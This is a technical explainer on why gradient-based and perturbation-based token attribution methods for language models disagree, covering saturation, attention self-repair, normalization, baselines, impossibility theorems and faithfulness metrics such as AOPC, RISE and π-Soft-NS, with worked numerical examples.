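Gradients measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes, but people asking what is important usually want to know the effect of a larger change, such as deleting a word or switching off an attention head. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and the rest comes from specific features of the network, most of which affect the scores in recognizable ways.

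### Saturation

A function saturates when its output stops responding to further increases in its inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that computes $\min(1, a+b)$. At $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2, past the point where the output levels off. Both derivatives are 0, so the gradient and gradient×input give each input a score of 0. Leave-one-out also gives 0, because setting $a$ to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and an unchanged output. But setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

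IG follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both derivatives are 1 over the first half of the line, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the line, so each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change of 1.

This works only with enough integration steps. With a single step, each input still gets 0. Five evenly spaced steps give sums of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so two of the five derivatives are 1 and each input gets 0.4.

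In a transformer, the same flattening occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, or when an activation function receives a large negative input. Using a probability as the target adds another saturating function at the output, and using a logit difference avoids this.

The typical symptom is a set of scores that are all small even though the output is far from its baseline value. You can check for this by adding up the gradient×input scores and comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes one extra forward pass. In the example, the total is 0 but the output changes by 1.

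### Self-repair in attention

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found a related problem inside the attention block. When a head attends to several positions that carry similar information, lowering the attention score of one has little effect, because softmax moves its weight to the others. This is a form of self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for a removed part.

The derivation takes two steps. For one query position, let $s_j$ be the attention scores, $p_j$ the weights after softmax and $v_j$ the value vectors, so that the head outputs $o = \sum_k p_k v_k$. Write $c_k = \nabla_o f \cdot v_k$ for the amount that value $k$ contributes to the target per unit of weight. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

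$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_j} = p_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j).$$

Multiplying by $c_k$ and summing over the positions gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = p_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k p_k c_k\Big).$$

The bracket is value $j$'s contribution minus the weighted average contribution. If the values at all the heavily attended positions contribute about equally, the average is close to their contributions, so the bracket is close to zero for each of them.

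In this example, an attention head has scores (2, 2, −2) and one-dimensional values (1, 1, 0), and its output is the target. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 7.39 and 0.14, so the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. The gradient of the output with respect to the first score is 0.495 × (1 − 0.991), or about 0.0045. Removing the first position from the softmax lowers the output to 0.982, a drop of only 0.009. Removing the first two positions together lowers it to 0, a drop of 0.991, which is about 56 times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

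The bracketed term is also close to zero when one position has nearly all the weight, because the average is then mostly that position's own value. With scores (6, 0, 0) and values (1, 0, 0), the gradient is again tiny, but ablation still shows the dependence.

| Drop in output, or gradient | Two positions agree | One position dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Gradient for the first score | 0.0045 | 0.0049 |
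| Drop after removing the first position | 0.009 | 0.995 |
| Drop after removing the first two | 0.991 | 0.995 |

Comparing gradients with leave-one-out would therefore reveal the error in the right-hand column but not the error in the middle column, where both methods give nearly zero.

The formula covers only the gradient that flows through the attention scores. A token also receives gradient through its value vector, multiplied by $p_j$, and the bracket doesn't affect that part. In the first example, each of the two agreeing positions still gets 0.495 for its value, so a token that states a fact can score well. The lost credit belongs to the query, the keys and the earlier components that produced them, which determined where the head attended. If a head finds the fact by matching a name in the question, the name may get almost no credit for the match.

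To test whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for attention heads and query positions where at least two positions contributed substantially to the output. They ablated the two largest attention scores separately, then together. On Llama-3.2 1B, with the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They report similar plots for three other models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

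This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in trained models, but it doesn't establish how much the mechanism distorts scores overall, because GIM selected cases where it was likely to occur. GIM also measured the effect inside the attention layer, by the change in $\sum_k p_k c_k$, so that later components couldn't compensate. The measurement therefore doesn't show how much the model's final answer would change. The paper's proposed repair, also called GIM, alters the backward pass to restore some of the missing credit.

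Self-repair can also involve later layers. Edin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some heads and neurons suppressed signals from earlier layers, and suppressed them less when those signals were missing. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7, the total derivative is 0.3. This is the correct net effect of a small change, but the component's direct contribution is more than three times as large.

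Attention self-repair is most likely when a prompt contains the same information twice. A sign of it is that removing either copy alone changes almost nothing but removing both changes the answer, so testing one token at a time can't reveal it.

### Normalization

Layer normalization rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so multiplying the hidden state by any positive number doesn't change the result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the model's output depends on the hidden state only through this normalization, the gradient×input scores of the hidden state's components therefore sum to zero, apart from the same small effect, even when the hidden state strongly influences the output.

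Let $h$ be the final hidden state, just before the last normalization. Since $f(th) = f(h)$ for every positive $t$, the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero. At $t = 1$, by the chain rule, that derivative is $h \cdot \nabla_h f$. The hidden state is a sum of contributions $u_i$ from the embedding and every component, so

$$\sum_i u_i \cdot \nabla_h f = h \cdot \nabla_h f = 0.$$

The gradient×input scores for these direct contributions sum to zero whether the logit is 2 or 20. Some components have to get negative scores to balance the positive ones, even if they wrote nothing related to the predicted token.

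A two-dimensional example shows where the negative scores come from. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the hidden state is $h = (3, 4)$, with length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the target is the first coordinate of the result, its gradient at $h$ is (0.128, −0.096), and the components' scores are 0.384 and −0.384. The second component adds nothing to the first coordinate of $h$, but it gets a negative score because it makes $h$ longer, which makes the first coordinate smaller after the division.

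These scores roughly estimate the effect of removing each component. Removing the second raises the output from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4, and removing the first lowers it by 0.6. But the scores can't be used as shares of the output, because they add up to zero. Holding the length fixed at 5 instead gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

Normalization can also hide a contribution completely. If two components write (3, 0) and (1, 0), the normalized state is (1, 0), and it stays the same when either component is removed. The gradient for the first coordinate is also zero. When large positive and negative component scores nearly cancel, normalization may be the cause, especially if many of the negative scores belong to components with large outputs.

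### Products and gates

The zero total under normalization and the doubled score in the earlier query-and-key example are two cases of one rule. If $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ for every positive $t$, differentiating at $t = 1$ gives

$$x \cdot \nabla f = k f(x).$$

A linear function has $k = 1$, so its gradient×input scores add up to the output. A normalized function has $k = 0$, so its scores add up to zero. A product of two linear functions of the same input has $k = 2$, so its scores add up to twice the output.

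Each product in a transformer can cause this doubling. Attention scores have $k = 2$ if the queries and keys are linear in the hidden state. When attention weights multiply values, the same token affects both factors, through its key and its value, although softmax makes the weights a more complicated function of the hidden state. In a Llama-style MLP block, one factor is a gate, a projection of the hidden state passed through the activation function $\text{SiLU}(u) = u/(1 + e^{-u})$. For large positive $u$, the gate is almost linear, so the block's $k$ is about 2.

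A closed gate causes the opposite problem. Suppose the output is $5 \cdot \text{SiLU}(2 - 6b)$, where $b = 1$ represents a token that closes the gate, such as "not". Without the token, the output is 5 × 1.76 = 8.8. With it, SiLU's input is −4 and the output is −0.36, so the token lowers the output by 9.2. Gradient×input gives the token a score of +1.6. The score is too small because SiLU is nearly flat at −4, and it has the wrong sign because SiLU isn't monotonic and slopes downward there. IG from $b = 0$ gives the correct −9.2, because $b$ is the only input and so receives the whole change.

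Double counting often shows up as a total larger than $f(x) - f(x')$. A closed gate shows up as a small or wrong-signed score for a token whose removal changes the output a great deal. A deep model has many products and normalization layers, and their errors can offset each other, so a total that looks right doesn't prove that the individual scores are right.

### Noisy gradients

Near a bend in the function, a small change in input can cause a large change in gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and gradient×input are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but gradient×input is 10.1. The method assigns the remaining −10 to the unit's constant term, or bias, which a heat-map of token scores doesn't show. IG with a baseline of zero gives 0.1, because the derivative is 1 only over the last 0.1 of the path.

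Smooth activation functions such as SiLU spread this jump over a short interval, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A deep network has many such bends, and the gradient at the input depends on all of them.

The effect of this noise depends on how the gradient vector is converted to a score. If each of 4,096 gradient coordinates has an independent random error of about 0.01, the norm of the error is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.64$, so an irrelevant token could get a saliency score of 0.64 from noise alone. The gradient's dot product with an embedding of length 1 has an error of only about 0.01, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

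A user can test for noise by adding small random numbers to the embeddings, or by swapping a word for a close synonym, and then recomputing the scores. If the output barely changes but the ranking of tokens does, the original ranking depended on local irregularities. A user can't detect this from a single gradient because the scores look equally definite either way.

### The baseline and the path

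IG deals with saturation and double counting by using gradients from the whole path, but it therefore depends on how the model behaves at inputs that don't correspond to real text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists several baselines for language models, each of which defines a different comparison: zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text. Even if both ends of the path are real tokens, a point halfway between their embeddings generally corresponds to no word. The model never encountered such vectors in training, so the gradients there may reflect arbitrary behaviour. One variant of IG uses a curved path that stays closer to real embeddings.

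The zero baseline has another problem in models that normalize the embedding before the first attention block, as Llama-style models do. Multiplying the embedding by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 has almost no effect on the block's input unless $\alpha$ is very small. If the embedding's typical coordinate has size 1, this scaling multiplies the normalized embedding by $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the constant that prevents division by zero.

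With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 50 evenly spaced steps, the first step is at $\alpha = 0.02$, where the normalized embedding already has 99 percent of its full size, so nearly all the change in the first block's input happens between the baseline and the first step. The sum of the scores can then miss a large part of $f(x) - f(x')$, and adding steps reduces the error only slowly. The change is more gradual if the embeddings have much smaller coordinates.

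The choice of baseline can also hide a token's importance. IG multiplies the average gradient by $x - x'$, so a token identical to the baseline always gets a score of zero. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied IG inside the layers of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. To explain the attention output at one token, they set every position's baseline to that token's own vector. The token's own score was then automatically zero, so they had to estimate it separately.

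One experiment compared combinations of baselines by multiplying the scores for the attention and MLP parts and checking whether the product matched the integrated gradients (IG) scores for the whole layer. The choice of attention baseline accounted for most of the difference in how well they matched, and the choice of MLP baseline for very little. Because this test measures consistency between two sets of IG scores, it can't establish that either describes the model correctly. It does suggest that the attention baseline needs the more careful choice.

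Checking the sum of the IG scores can't detect a poor baseline, because the scores add up for any baseline. A better test is to repeat the calculation with two or three reasonable baselines and see which rankings stay the same. To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or averaged the scores over baselines made by shuffling the sequence. For a question about a document, a comparable baseline might be the same prompt with an unrelated document of equal length.

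### Credit for redundant causes

Some disagreements would remain even if every calculation were exact. In $\min(1, a+b)$ at $a = b = 1$, either input is enough to produce the full output. Three reasonable definitions of importance give three different scores:

| Definition of importance | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when only this input is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the total change (IG from zero) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
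| Rise in output when only this input is added to the baseline | 1 | 1 |

Edin and colleagues argue that redundant causes deserve credit. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. Removing one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, yet we hold both responsible. Likewise, they argue, two attention scores that carry the same answer should both count as important, even though ablating either one alone has no effect.

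They limit this to components that were contributing before anyone intervened. A backup head that becomes active only after another head is removed should get no credit for the original output. Similarly, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the shooting in Sarajevo and later died of cancer, we wouldn't count cancer as a cause of his actual death.

A removal test instead measures whether the output changes when one part is removed and everything else stays. By that standard, 0 is the correct score for each soldier.

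The right standard depends on the purpose. For someone shortening a prompt, a score of zero for a repeated sentence is useful, as long as they delete only one copy. An auditor, however, may want to know whether a model used an applicant's nationality. If the application mentions it twice, leave-one-out can give both mentions a score of zero even though the decision depended on them. The auditor needs a method that credits redundant causes, or a test that removes all mentions together.

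The rule about backups can assign credit differently in two networks that always give the same output, a drawback that the firing-squad example doesn't show. Suppose one network computes $a + (1-a)b$. At $a = b = 1$, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so $b$ is an inactive backup and the rule gives all the credit to $a$. If another network computes $b + (1-b)a$, the rule gives all the credit to $b$ at the same inputs. The outputs always match because both expressions equal $a + b - ab$.

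IG gives 0.5 to each input in both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to give the same scores to networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. No method with this property can distinguish active causes from inactive backups. Edin and colleagues' rule requires looking at the values inside the network and accepting that two networks with identical behaviour may get different explanations.

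Gradient methods can give redundant components too little credit, but they sometimes rank them highly. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured the gradients of component weights in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing some high-ranked components one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points each, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

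### The impossibility theorems

IG's scores add up correctly and include saturated inputs, but a positive score doesn't reliably mean that more of that input would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that using the score to predict this can be no better than guessing. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness here also allows several baselines, with the average of their outputs replacing $f(x')$. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. IG satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

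The idea is already visible with one input $t$, a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1. Here are three models:

| Model | IG score at $t = 1$ | Slope at $t = 1$ | Output at $t = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| $\min(2t,\, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(2t,\, 3 - 2t)$ | 1 | −2 | 0.9 |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Each has only one input, so completeness requires that input's score to be 1. But a small increase in the input would raise one model's output, leave another's unchanged and lower the third's.

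The same is true with many inputs. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that if a model depends only on input $j$, any method that is complete and gives zero to inputs the model ignores, as IG does, must give input $j$ a score of $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$ and every other input zero. By linearity, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score is the corresponding difference. Each score then depends only on the function's values at two points, regardless of its values elsewhere.

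The theorem itself concerns a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Someone answers it by looking only at the attribution scores. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "yes" across all models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity the lowest probability of answering "no" across all models for which "no" is correct. Then

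$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

A biased coin that gives "yes" with probability $q$ does equally well, because its sensitivity is $q$ and its specificity is $1 - q$, which add up to 1.

The main step of the proof compares the first and third models in the table. They have the same score, so a person who sees only the score must answer "yes" with the same probability $r$ for both. The person is then right with probability $r$ for the first model and $1 - r$ for the third. These add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities of being right add up to at most 1.

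The argument depends on two conditions. First, the class of possible models has to include pairs that behave differently near the input but get the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since it requires only a few extra bends in the function. Second, the baseline has to lie outside the region that the question is about. If the question is whether the output rises between $t = 0.9$ and $t = 1$, IG with a baseline of 0.9 answers it, because the score is $f(1) - f(0.9)$.

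The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient. The plain gradient distinguishes the three models in the table because it measures the slope, but it isn't better than complete methods in general. It is reliable only for changes small enough that the slope stays about the same, and it gives the second model a score of zero even though the input accounts for that model's entire output.

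The inequality describes the worst case over a class of models, so IG may do much better than a coin toss on a particular trained model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make this more precise for smooth models by proving that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to inputs the model ignores, its scores equal the gradient times $x - x'$ plus the scores the method gives to a remainder that depends on the model's curvature.

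For $2a + ab$ at (1, 3), for example, gradient×input gives (5, 3). The remainder is $(a-1)(b-3)$, for which IG gives (−1.5, −1.5). Adding these scores gives the IG result for the full function, (3.5, 1.5). Under mild further conditions, the remainder's scores are at most a multiple of the largest curvature. IG and gradient×input therefore almost agree in a nearly linear model, where both reflect the slope, but the remainder can outweigh the gradient term when the model is strongly curved.

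The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as IG does. Summaries sometimes change this meaning, as when Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The theorem's main condition is the Rashomon property, which means roughly that several different models fit the data about equally well. The result matters much less for explaining one fixed model than for finding a ranking that holds across retrained models.

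Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can do better than more complex attribution methods. In the table, one extra forward pass at $t = 1.05$ distinguishes all three models. With text, small changes to an embedding rarely correspond to anything a person could write, so it is usually more relevant to test what happens when a word is replaced. With a padding baseline, the IG score for "not" is its share of the change in output between padding and the full prompt. This doesn't show whether replacing "not" with "rarely" would change the answer, and the direct way to find out is to make the replacement and run the model again.

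## How to test whether importance scores are faithful

Researchers don't know the true importance of each token to a trained language model, so they test importance scores indirectly. In most tests, they remove tokens in order of their scores and track how the output changes. In others, they put a known piece of evidence in the prompt and check whether it gets a high score, or replace the model's weights with random numbers and check whether the scores change.

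### Removing tokens in order

A removal test takes the $N$ tokens of a prompt in some order, removes them one after another and runs the model after each step. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input without the first $k$ tokens in that order. The average drop in the target $f$ goes by the name of area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big).$$

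*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines the two standard measures from this formula. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, and lower is better because removing unimportant tokens should change the prediction little. Ferrando and colleagues use only a few cut-offs, from 0 to 50 percent of the tokens, and compute sufficiency by keeping the top tokens and dropping the rest. Keeping the top $k$ tokens is the same as removing the lowest $N-k$, so the two versions differ only in which steps they average.

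Plotting the output after each removal gives a deletion curve. RISE, a measure that began with images, first rescales the curve so that it runs from 1 for the full input to 0 for the empty one:

$$r_k = \frac{f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(N)})}{f(x) - f(x^{(N)})}, \qquad \text{RISE} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{r_0 + r_N}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} r_k\Big).$$

The second expression is the area under the curve, and a small area means that the output fell early.

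In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "bland soup and slow service" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.10 when a neutral token replaces each word. An attribution method ranks the words, from most to least important, as "bland", "slow", "service", "soup", "and".

| Words removed | Highest first | Rescaled ($r_k$) | Lowest first | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
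| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Removing the highest-scored words first lowers the probability by 0.40, 0.64, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.80 as more words are removed. The average of these drops, 0.68, is the comprehensiveness. Removing the lowest-scored words first gives an average drop of 0.26, which is the sufficiency. A random order gives 0.456 for both measures. The RISE score is 0.25 for the method and 0.53 for random orders.

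On a single prompt, RISE and comprehensiveness contain the same information. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\text{RISE} = 1 - \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{f(x) - f(x^{(N)})} + \frac{1}{2N},$$

which here is 1 − 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.25. The two therefore always rank methods identically on one prompt, and can differ over many prompts only because RISE gives each prompt's range equal weight. The insertion curve, which starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scored tokens first, isn't new evidence either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that it is the lowest-first deletion curve read backwards.

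### Testing the size of the scores

All these measures use only the ranking. Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) also tests whether the sizes of the scores match the drops in output. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes how to calculate it. Let $m_k$ be the share of the total score held by tokens still in the input after step $k$. For deletion, MAS adds the mismatch $|m_k - r_k|$ to the curve, caps the result at 1 and takes the area under it, so a lower value is again better.

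Suppose the method in the example gave the words scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. The remaining shares are then 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 0 and 0. These match the rescaled curve exactly, so the mismatch is zero and MAS equals RISE, at 0.25. A second method that ranks the words the same way but gives flatter scores of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 has the same RISE but an MAS of 0.40.

When tokens interact, the correct score sizes depend on the order of removal. Suppose removing either of two tokens takes the output from 1 to 0. If a method scores each token 0.5, its remaining share after the first removal is 0.5 although the output is already 0, so its MAS is 0.5. A method that scores one token 1 and the other 0 gets the best possible MAS, 0.25, even though the tokens play identical roles.

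Implementations of these metrics also differ. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces the deletion curve with its running minimum before calculating MAS, so a later rise in the output doesn't count. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by signed scores for RISE but uses only the positive scores for MAS. In its comparison of seven methods on Qwen3-8B, FlashTrace had the best RISE but only the fourth-best MAS on a task of looking up two hidden keys.

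### Long answers

For a generated answer, a tester can keep the original answer fixed and measure its log-probability while removing prompt tokens, as Liang and colleagues do. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences instead, which takes fewer runs. The model still reads the earlier part of the fixed answer, so a fact already mentioned there stays available after the tester removes it from the prompt. Most of the drop in log-probability therefore comes from the answer's first mention of the fact, and very little from later mentions.

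The alternative is to let the model write a new answer each time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this, then uses a second model to judge whether the new text supports the original sentence. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good here, the reverse of the usual convention, because the scores measure how much support remains rather than how much is lost. Removing the evidence had a limited effect for every method tested, since a language model can write a plausible biography from memory.

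### What removal tests get wrong

A prompt with a third of its words blanked out is unlike the text most language models were trained on. If the output collapses, the missing words may have been important, or the model may handle strange inputs badly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that unnatural inputs can even make a model refuse to answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts masking as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts, which rules out ordinary left-to-right models. BERT was trained on masked text, but with only about 15 percent of tokens selected for prediction, while a deletion curve continues until every token is masked.

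Facts the model has memorized cause the opposite error. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, blanking out that sentence won't change the model's answer to a question about the capital. A low comprehensiveness score then doesn't show whether the model ignored the sentence or used it but could also answer from memory.

The test result also depends on whether a token is deleted or replaced, and on what replaces it. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which is likely to flip a sentiment classifier. Deletion also shortens the text and shifts every later token. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves a gap that the classifier may fill with "very" or "not". Models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used GPT-2's end-of-sequence token instead. That token separates documents in GPT-2's training data, so placing it mid-sentence may make the model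 give less weight to everything before it, which is a bigger change than losing one word.

Removal tests also favour methods that themselves remove tokens. The first step of a comprehensiveness test removes one token. Leave-one-out with the same target and replacement picks the token whose removal causes the largest drop, so no method can beat it at that step. Edin and colleagues used the same mask token to test the scores and to compute them for five of their eight methods, an advantage that gradient×input and attention didn't have. Ferrando and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such tests favour perturbation methods and attributed this to noise from unfamiliar inputs.

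In the extreme case, a program could search for the order with the highest comprehensiveness and get a perfect result without describing anything inside the model. Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores are for, as with credit for redundant inputs.

The tests still have some value. Ferrando and colleagues also cite a comparison of faithfulness metrics in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better than other well-known metrics at distinguishing faithful scores from random ones.

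### Comparing models and tasks

If one model has higher comprehensiveness than another, its explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models whose correct scores are known. Both have four inputs, all equal to 1, and both output 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so removing inputs in that order causes drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give 0.90. Both sets of scores are perfectly faithful, and the second model's comprehensiveness is higher because it relies on fewer inputs.

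Interactions between inputs also change the highest possible comprehensiveness score. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the limit is 0.6 when either of two inputs is enough, because removing the first changes nothing, and 0.925 when both are necessary. In trained models, the average upper limit on short Yelp reviews was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models.

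They propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Finding the exact limits requires testing $N!$ orders, which is 479 million for 12 words. A beam search, which keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orders at each step, takes about $BN^2$ forward passes. With $B = 5$, the search took about ten minutes for one 512-token input on BERT, a model of 110 million parameters. News classifiers needed $B = 1{,}000$. Rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Rescaling is therefore seldom worth the computing time just to choose a method for one model.

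Tasks differ in the same way. In Liang and colleagues' results, every method had a RISE below 0.2 when the question asked for two hidden keys and at least 0.35 when it asked for eight. An answer that depends on more of the prompt loses its support more gradually, so the higher numbers alone don't show that the methods did worse. The comparison didn't include random scores, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the task.

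### Random scores and the number of words kept

A random baseline can itself be unfair if a test lets methods remove different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, found this problem in two metrics called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, short for soft normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The metrics don't remove tokens in order. They treat each score $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping word $i$, and set the embeddings of the other words to zero. The change in the model's next-token distribution from $P$ to $Q$ is the Hellinger distance

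$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{P_v} - \sqrt{Q_v}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $H_0$ be the distance when all embeddings are zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scored words tend to stay, and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0},$$

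and higher is better for both.

The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. Uniform random scores average 0.5, so they keep about half the text. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient×input kept 19 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Their Soft-NS results were 0.132, 0.086 and 0.032, in the same order, so the metric partly measured how much of the review was left.

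Huang and Chan's corrected versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that the average becomes a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 of four words on average. Raising them to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7 words on average, or $\pi = 0.425$, and leaves the ranking unchanged. The final result is the area under the curve as $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95. A score of exactly zero remains zero at any power, so a method that gives zero to half the words can't reach $\pi$ above 0.5.

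Fixing the share didn't put random scores reliably in last place. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the January 2026 paper that also timed attribution methods, the same researchers report these π-Soft-NS results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight:

| π-Soft-NS (higher is better) | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
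| Random scores | 0.707 | 0.595 | 0.427 |
| Gradient×input | 0.698 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

On one metric, gradient×input scored better than random scores on SST2 (single sentences from film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), but slightly worse on IMDb. On π-Soft-NC, random scores did better on all three datasets, which put them ahead in four of the six comparisons.

Results for smaller models conflict. In the same paper, random scores came last on average by π-Soft-NS for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Grad-ELLM*, random scores came second of nine methods on average with Llama by both metrics, and first with Mistral by π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on words throughout the context, so scattered gaps disrupt it more than the loss of a few key words, but they didn't test this.

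These results could mean that gradient scores contain little information, or that the metrics measure something other than importance. Other results in *Grad-ELLM* suggest that the metrics are at least part of the problem. On SST2 with Llama, Value Zeroing came last by π-Soft-NS but was best on both the deletion and insertion curves. Random scores came second by π-Soft-NS and last on the insertion curve. On BoolQ, random scores had a π-Soft-NC of 2.38, so partly blanking the prompts changed the output, in relative terms, more than twice as much as blanking them completely. Soft masking was meant to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but a sentence with scattered zero embeddings is also unfamiliar.

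### Masking and retraining

Retraining the model on masked text addresses the objection that it never saw such text in training. An earlier image test, ROAR (remove and retrain), masked the highest-scored pixels in every image, trained a new model on the masked images and checked whether accuracy fell further than after random masking. The test fails when the data contain the same information twice. If a review contains both "great" and "liked" and the method correctly highlights "great", the new model can still learn from "liked", so accuracy stays high.

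Madsen and colleagues fixed this in 2021 by masking the top 10 percent of tokens, retraining, computing new scores with the new model, masking the next 10 percent, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked" in the next round. On an artificial problem with four redundant inputs, this recursive version of ROAR matched the correct removal order, but plain ROAR did not.

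To summarize each curve, they divided the area between the random curve $b$ and the method's curve $p$ by the largest area possible:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of tokens masked, and $b(1)$ is the performance with every token masked. A method that destroyed all usable information at once would score 100 percent, random masking scores 0, and a negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

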